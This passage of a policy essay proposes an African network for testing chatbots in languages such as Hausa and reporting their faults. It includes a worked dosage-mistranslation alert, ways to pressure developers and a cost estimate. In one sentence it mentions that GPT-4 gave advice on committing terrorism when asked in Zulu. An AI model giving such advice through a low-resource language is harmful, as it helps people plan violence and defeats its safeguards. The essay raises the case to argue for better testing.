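Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, propose a quicker start. The Africa AI Council, an initiative of Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, would gather existing experts in a temporary working group and then set up a permanent task force. They prefer this to waiting for national bodies, because national AI governance plans have timelines of 12 months, 24 months or longer. As countries built their own units, the task force would become a forum where those units exchange methods. The plan's weak point is the Council, which had no public agenda when they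 wrote. They expected it to avoid heavy regulation, so it may be reluctant to enter a dispute with a large developer. Wiaterek and Abungu also helped to write the 2025 proposal with Segun, so the two papers are not independent arguments for a regional body.

Part of that argument is about computing power. Segun and colleagues note that Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the UN Development Programme and the GSMA made computing power the priority of a new partnership. Scarce computing power is a good reason to pool resources for running very large models or training new ones, but a poor reason to centralise language tests, because evaluators can send prompts to an online model over an ordinary internet connection. The tests also need trained readers of Hausa, Oromo and Wolof, who are harder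 to find and live in different countries.

A network of university groups would be closer to those readers. It would also be harder to silence than an institute inside the AU, which answers to governments, including some that run the systems people may complain about. A government that put pressure on a university in Kampala would have no power over one in Dakar, and if one group lost its grant, the others could carry on. But a developer can easily ignore emails from 12 universities that each define failure differently.

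The best arrangement is probably a small central office with a university group for each language. EQuAfrica, the testing programme for African laboratories, already divides its work in a similar way. Segun and colleagues also want their institute to work closely with scholars across the continent, so their proposal is closer to this arrangement than it first appears. The African Hub could plausibly host the office, with Masakhane's members serving as readers, and the office could reach governments through the AU.

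### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a nurse in Katsina, in northern Nigeria, asks a chatbot to translate a prescription from English into Hausa for the mother of a ten-year-old. The prescription is for one paracetamol tablet every eight hours, or three a day, but the chatbot translates it as eight tablets a day. The nurse notices the error and takes a screenshot.

The first three days follow the IHR's deadlines for assessing an event and notifying the WHO.

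| Step | Owner | Deadline | Possible today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the answer, with a screenshot | Clinic in Katsina | Monday, 9:00 | **No.** The clinic has no desk to send it to |
| Log the report, ask for missing details and remove the nurse's name | Central office | Monday, 13:00 | **No.** Nobody runs the desk |
| Repeat the request three times, then try other medicines and doses | University group in Kano | Tuesday, 9:00 | Yes, but nobody has the duty |
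| Repeat it independently; three Hausa speakers and a pharmacist judge the answers | University group in Niamey, Niger | Wednesday, 9:00 | Yes, but nobody has the duty |
| Send the developer the prompts and answers | Central office | Wednesday, 12:00 | Yes, by ordinary email or complaint form |
| Warn clinics in Nigeria, Niger and other countries with many Hausa speakers | Central office, through a named person in each health ministry | Thursday, 9:00 | **No.** Nobody keeps a list of such people |
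| Acknowledge the alert | Developer | Thursday, 12:00 | Yes, but nobody can insist on it |
| Correct the fault or block such answers | Developer | The following Wednesday | Yes, but nobody can insist on it |
| Retest with prompts the developer has not seen | Both university groups | Two days after the correction | Yes, but nobody has the duty |

The gaps are where information has to pass from one institution to another. Hausa-speaking researchers could do the scientific work this week if someone told them about the fault and paid them.

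The desk should ask callers about "the app on your phone" rather than about AI. In a survey of 3,095 people for the Global Center, about two thirds of South Africans had a very limited grasp of the term "AI". Software could help send written reports to the right readers. TechAfrica News' *Pleias and GSMA Launch CommonLingua* (2026) describes a free model that supports 61 African languages.

The second group repeats the request instead of only reading the first group's answers, in case the researchers in Kano made a mistake. If neither group can reproduce the error, the office should keep the report open for a few weeks and look for similar reports.

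The network sends the warning before the developer fixes the error, because nobody can exploit a wrong dose as they could a jailbreak. The warning should name the chatbot, quote the bad sentence and tell staff what to do, such as comparing every number in a Hausa translation with the prescription. The other language groups can then test the chatbot on the same prescription, since a model that mistranslates "every eight hours" into Hausa may also do so in Fula or Kanuri.

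### What would make a developer act?

There seems to be no published case of a developer correcting a fault in an African language because outsiders found it. Wiaterek and colleagues mention that GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when asked in Zulu, and Orembo repeats the example of the mistranslated antibiotic. Neither says whether the developer fixed the fault. Newer models resist harmful requests in African languages better than older ones, but general improvements in training could explain that. Developers may also have made corrections without announcing them.

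The cheapest way for the network to put pressure on companies is publicity. It could publish how many days each one took to reply to an alert and to correct the fault. A company might ignore one complaint about Hausa but dislike coming last in a table that journalists and investors can read. Publicity works less well where institutions are weak, as Orembo argues, and for small languages, whose speakers may have no better model to switch to. Amir Banifatemi, who is responsible for AI ethics at the technology company Cognizant, described the wider problem at the launch of the Global South Network: "there is no penalty of not being safe".

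Governments can write penalties into their software contracts. A health ministry could set a minimum test score in each language its clinics use, require notice before a new version goes live and withhold payment if the company ignores an alert. Urvashi Aneja, whose organisation Digital Futures Lab helped to found the Global South Network, sees procurement as an important way for countries in this position to influence developers. Donors could impose the same terms. *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that some of the projects are for health care. If their funders made them report failures to a common desk, the desk would have regular users from its first day.

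A ministry's contract with a developer does not cover the free chatbot on a nurse's own phone. But that chatbot may run on the same model as the product the ministry pays for, so a correction made for the ministry could help the nurse too.

Threatening a company's access to the market is a stronger and more dangerous form of pressure. Nigeria blocked Twitter from June 2021 to January 2022 and lifted the ban after saying that the company had agreed to register in the country. So an African government with a large population can win concessions. But Nigeria's government also wanted the power to delete posts it disliked, and blocking a chatbot would deprive people of its good answers too. Smaller countries have less bargaining power, so Segun and colleagues want their proposed AU forum to negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all member states, with a mandate of at least ten years.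 The states could start with a modest shared demand for a named contact and a reply within 24 hours, which no government could use to censor anyone.

At the Indian summit in February 2026, leading developers promised to share data on how people use their models and to develop tests of multilingual performance. If developers broke down the usage data by language, it would help show how many people ask medical questions in Hausa.

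The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) reports President Emmanuel Macron as saying that participants in the talks had backed faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents. Six countries signed, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Call sets no deadlines and promises outside testing only "where appropriate". The French safety group CeSIA complained that it "lacks teeth". Google and Meta did not sign, so the Call does not bind, even morally, the company whose translation service mistranslated antibiotics as insecticide.

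It is also unclear whether eight tablets instead of three would count as a serious incident. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the text of the Call on the Dutch government's website, is about "frontier models" and risks that cross borders, and its signatories may have had cyberattacks in mind. The network could find out by sending the signatories its first confirmed alert and publishing their replies.

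### What would it cost?

TukaBench is the source for the price of 20 cents per label, and AfroBench is the source for the $2,500 price of running a large test collection on one model. The other prices in this estimate are assumptions, and local salaries could change the total considerably.

The estimate covers 25 languages and 20 new model versions a year, for example four each from five developers. Each version takes the test described earlier, with 680 prompts per language and the same amount of checking by native speakers.

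| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | About 21,900 per version, at 20 cents | $88,000 |
| Running the models and the judge | $2,500 per version | $50,000 |
| New prompts | A quarter of each set replaced, at $5 per prompt | $21,000 |
| Language coordinators | 25 half-time posts at $10,000 | $250,000 |
| Pharmacists and doctors | 10 hours a month per language, at $25 an hour | $75,000 |
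| Central office | Eight people at $40,000 | $320,000 |
| Rent, legal advice and other overheads | 20% of the above | $161,000 |
| **Total** | | **$965,000** |

Labels account for only about 9% of the total. The price of 20 cents per label may be too low, since a reader who needs two minutes for each answer would earn $6 an hour. At $1 per label, the total would rise to about $1.4 million. Tracking five types of harm separately, each with its own 680 prompts, would bring the total to about $1.7 million at the original price. The first year would cost about $77,000 more, to pay for writing the prompts.

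A million dollars a year is a lot of money for an African research group, though a large AI developer could easily afford it. Google's grant to Masakhane would have covered about three years, but it would have made the network depend on a company it was testing. A common fund would be safer, with governments, donors and companies all committing money for five years or more. An independent board would choose the languages and models, and no contributor would see results early. GOARN relies on voluntary contributions, which is a reason to settle these arrangements before the first alert instead of after a crisis.

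The network could also start small, with five languages, ten model versions and a central office of four people. On the same assumptions, the first year would cost about $310,000. More than half of that would pay for the central office, the part that nobody provides today.
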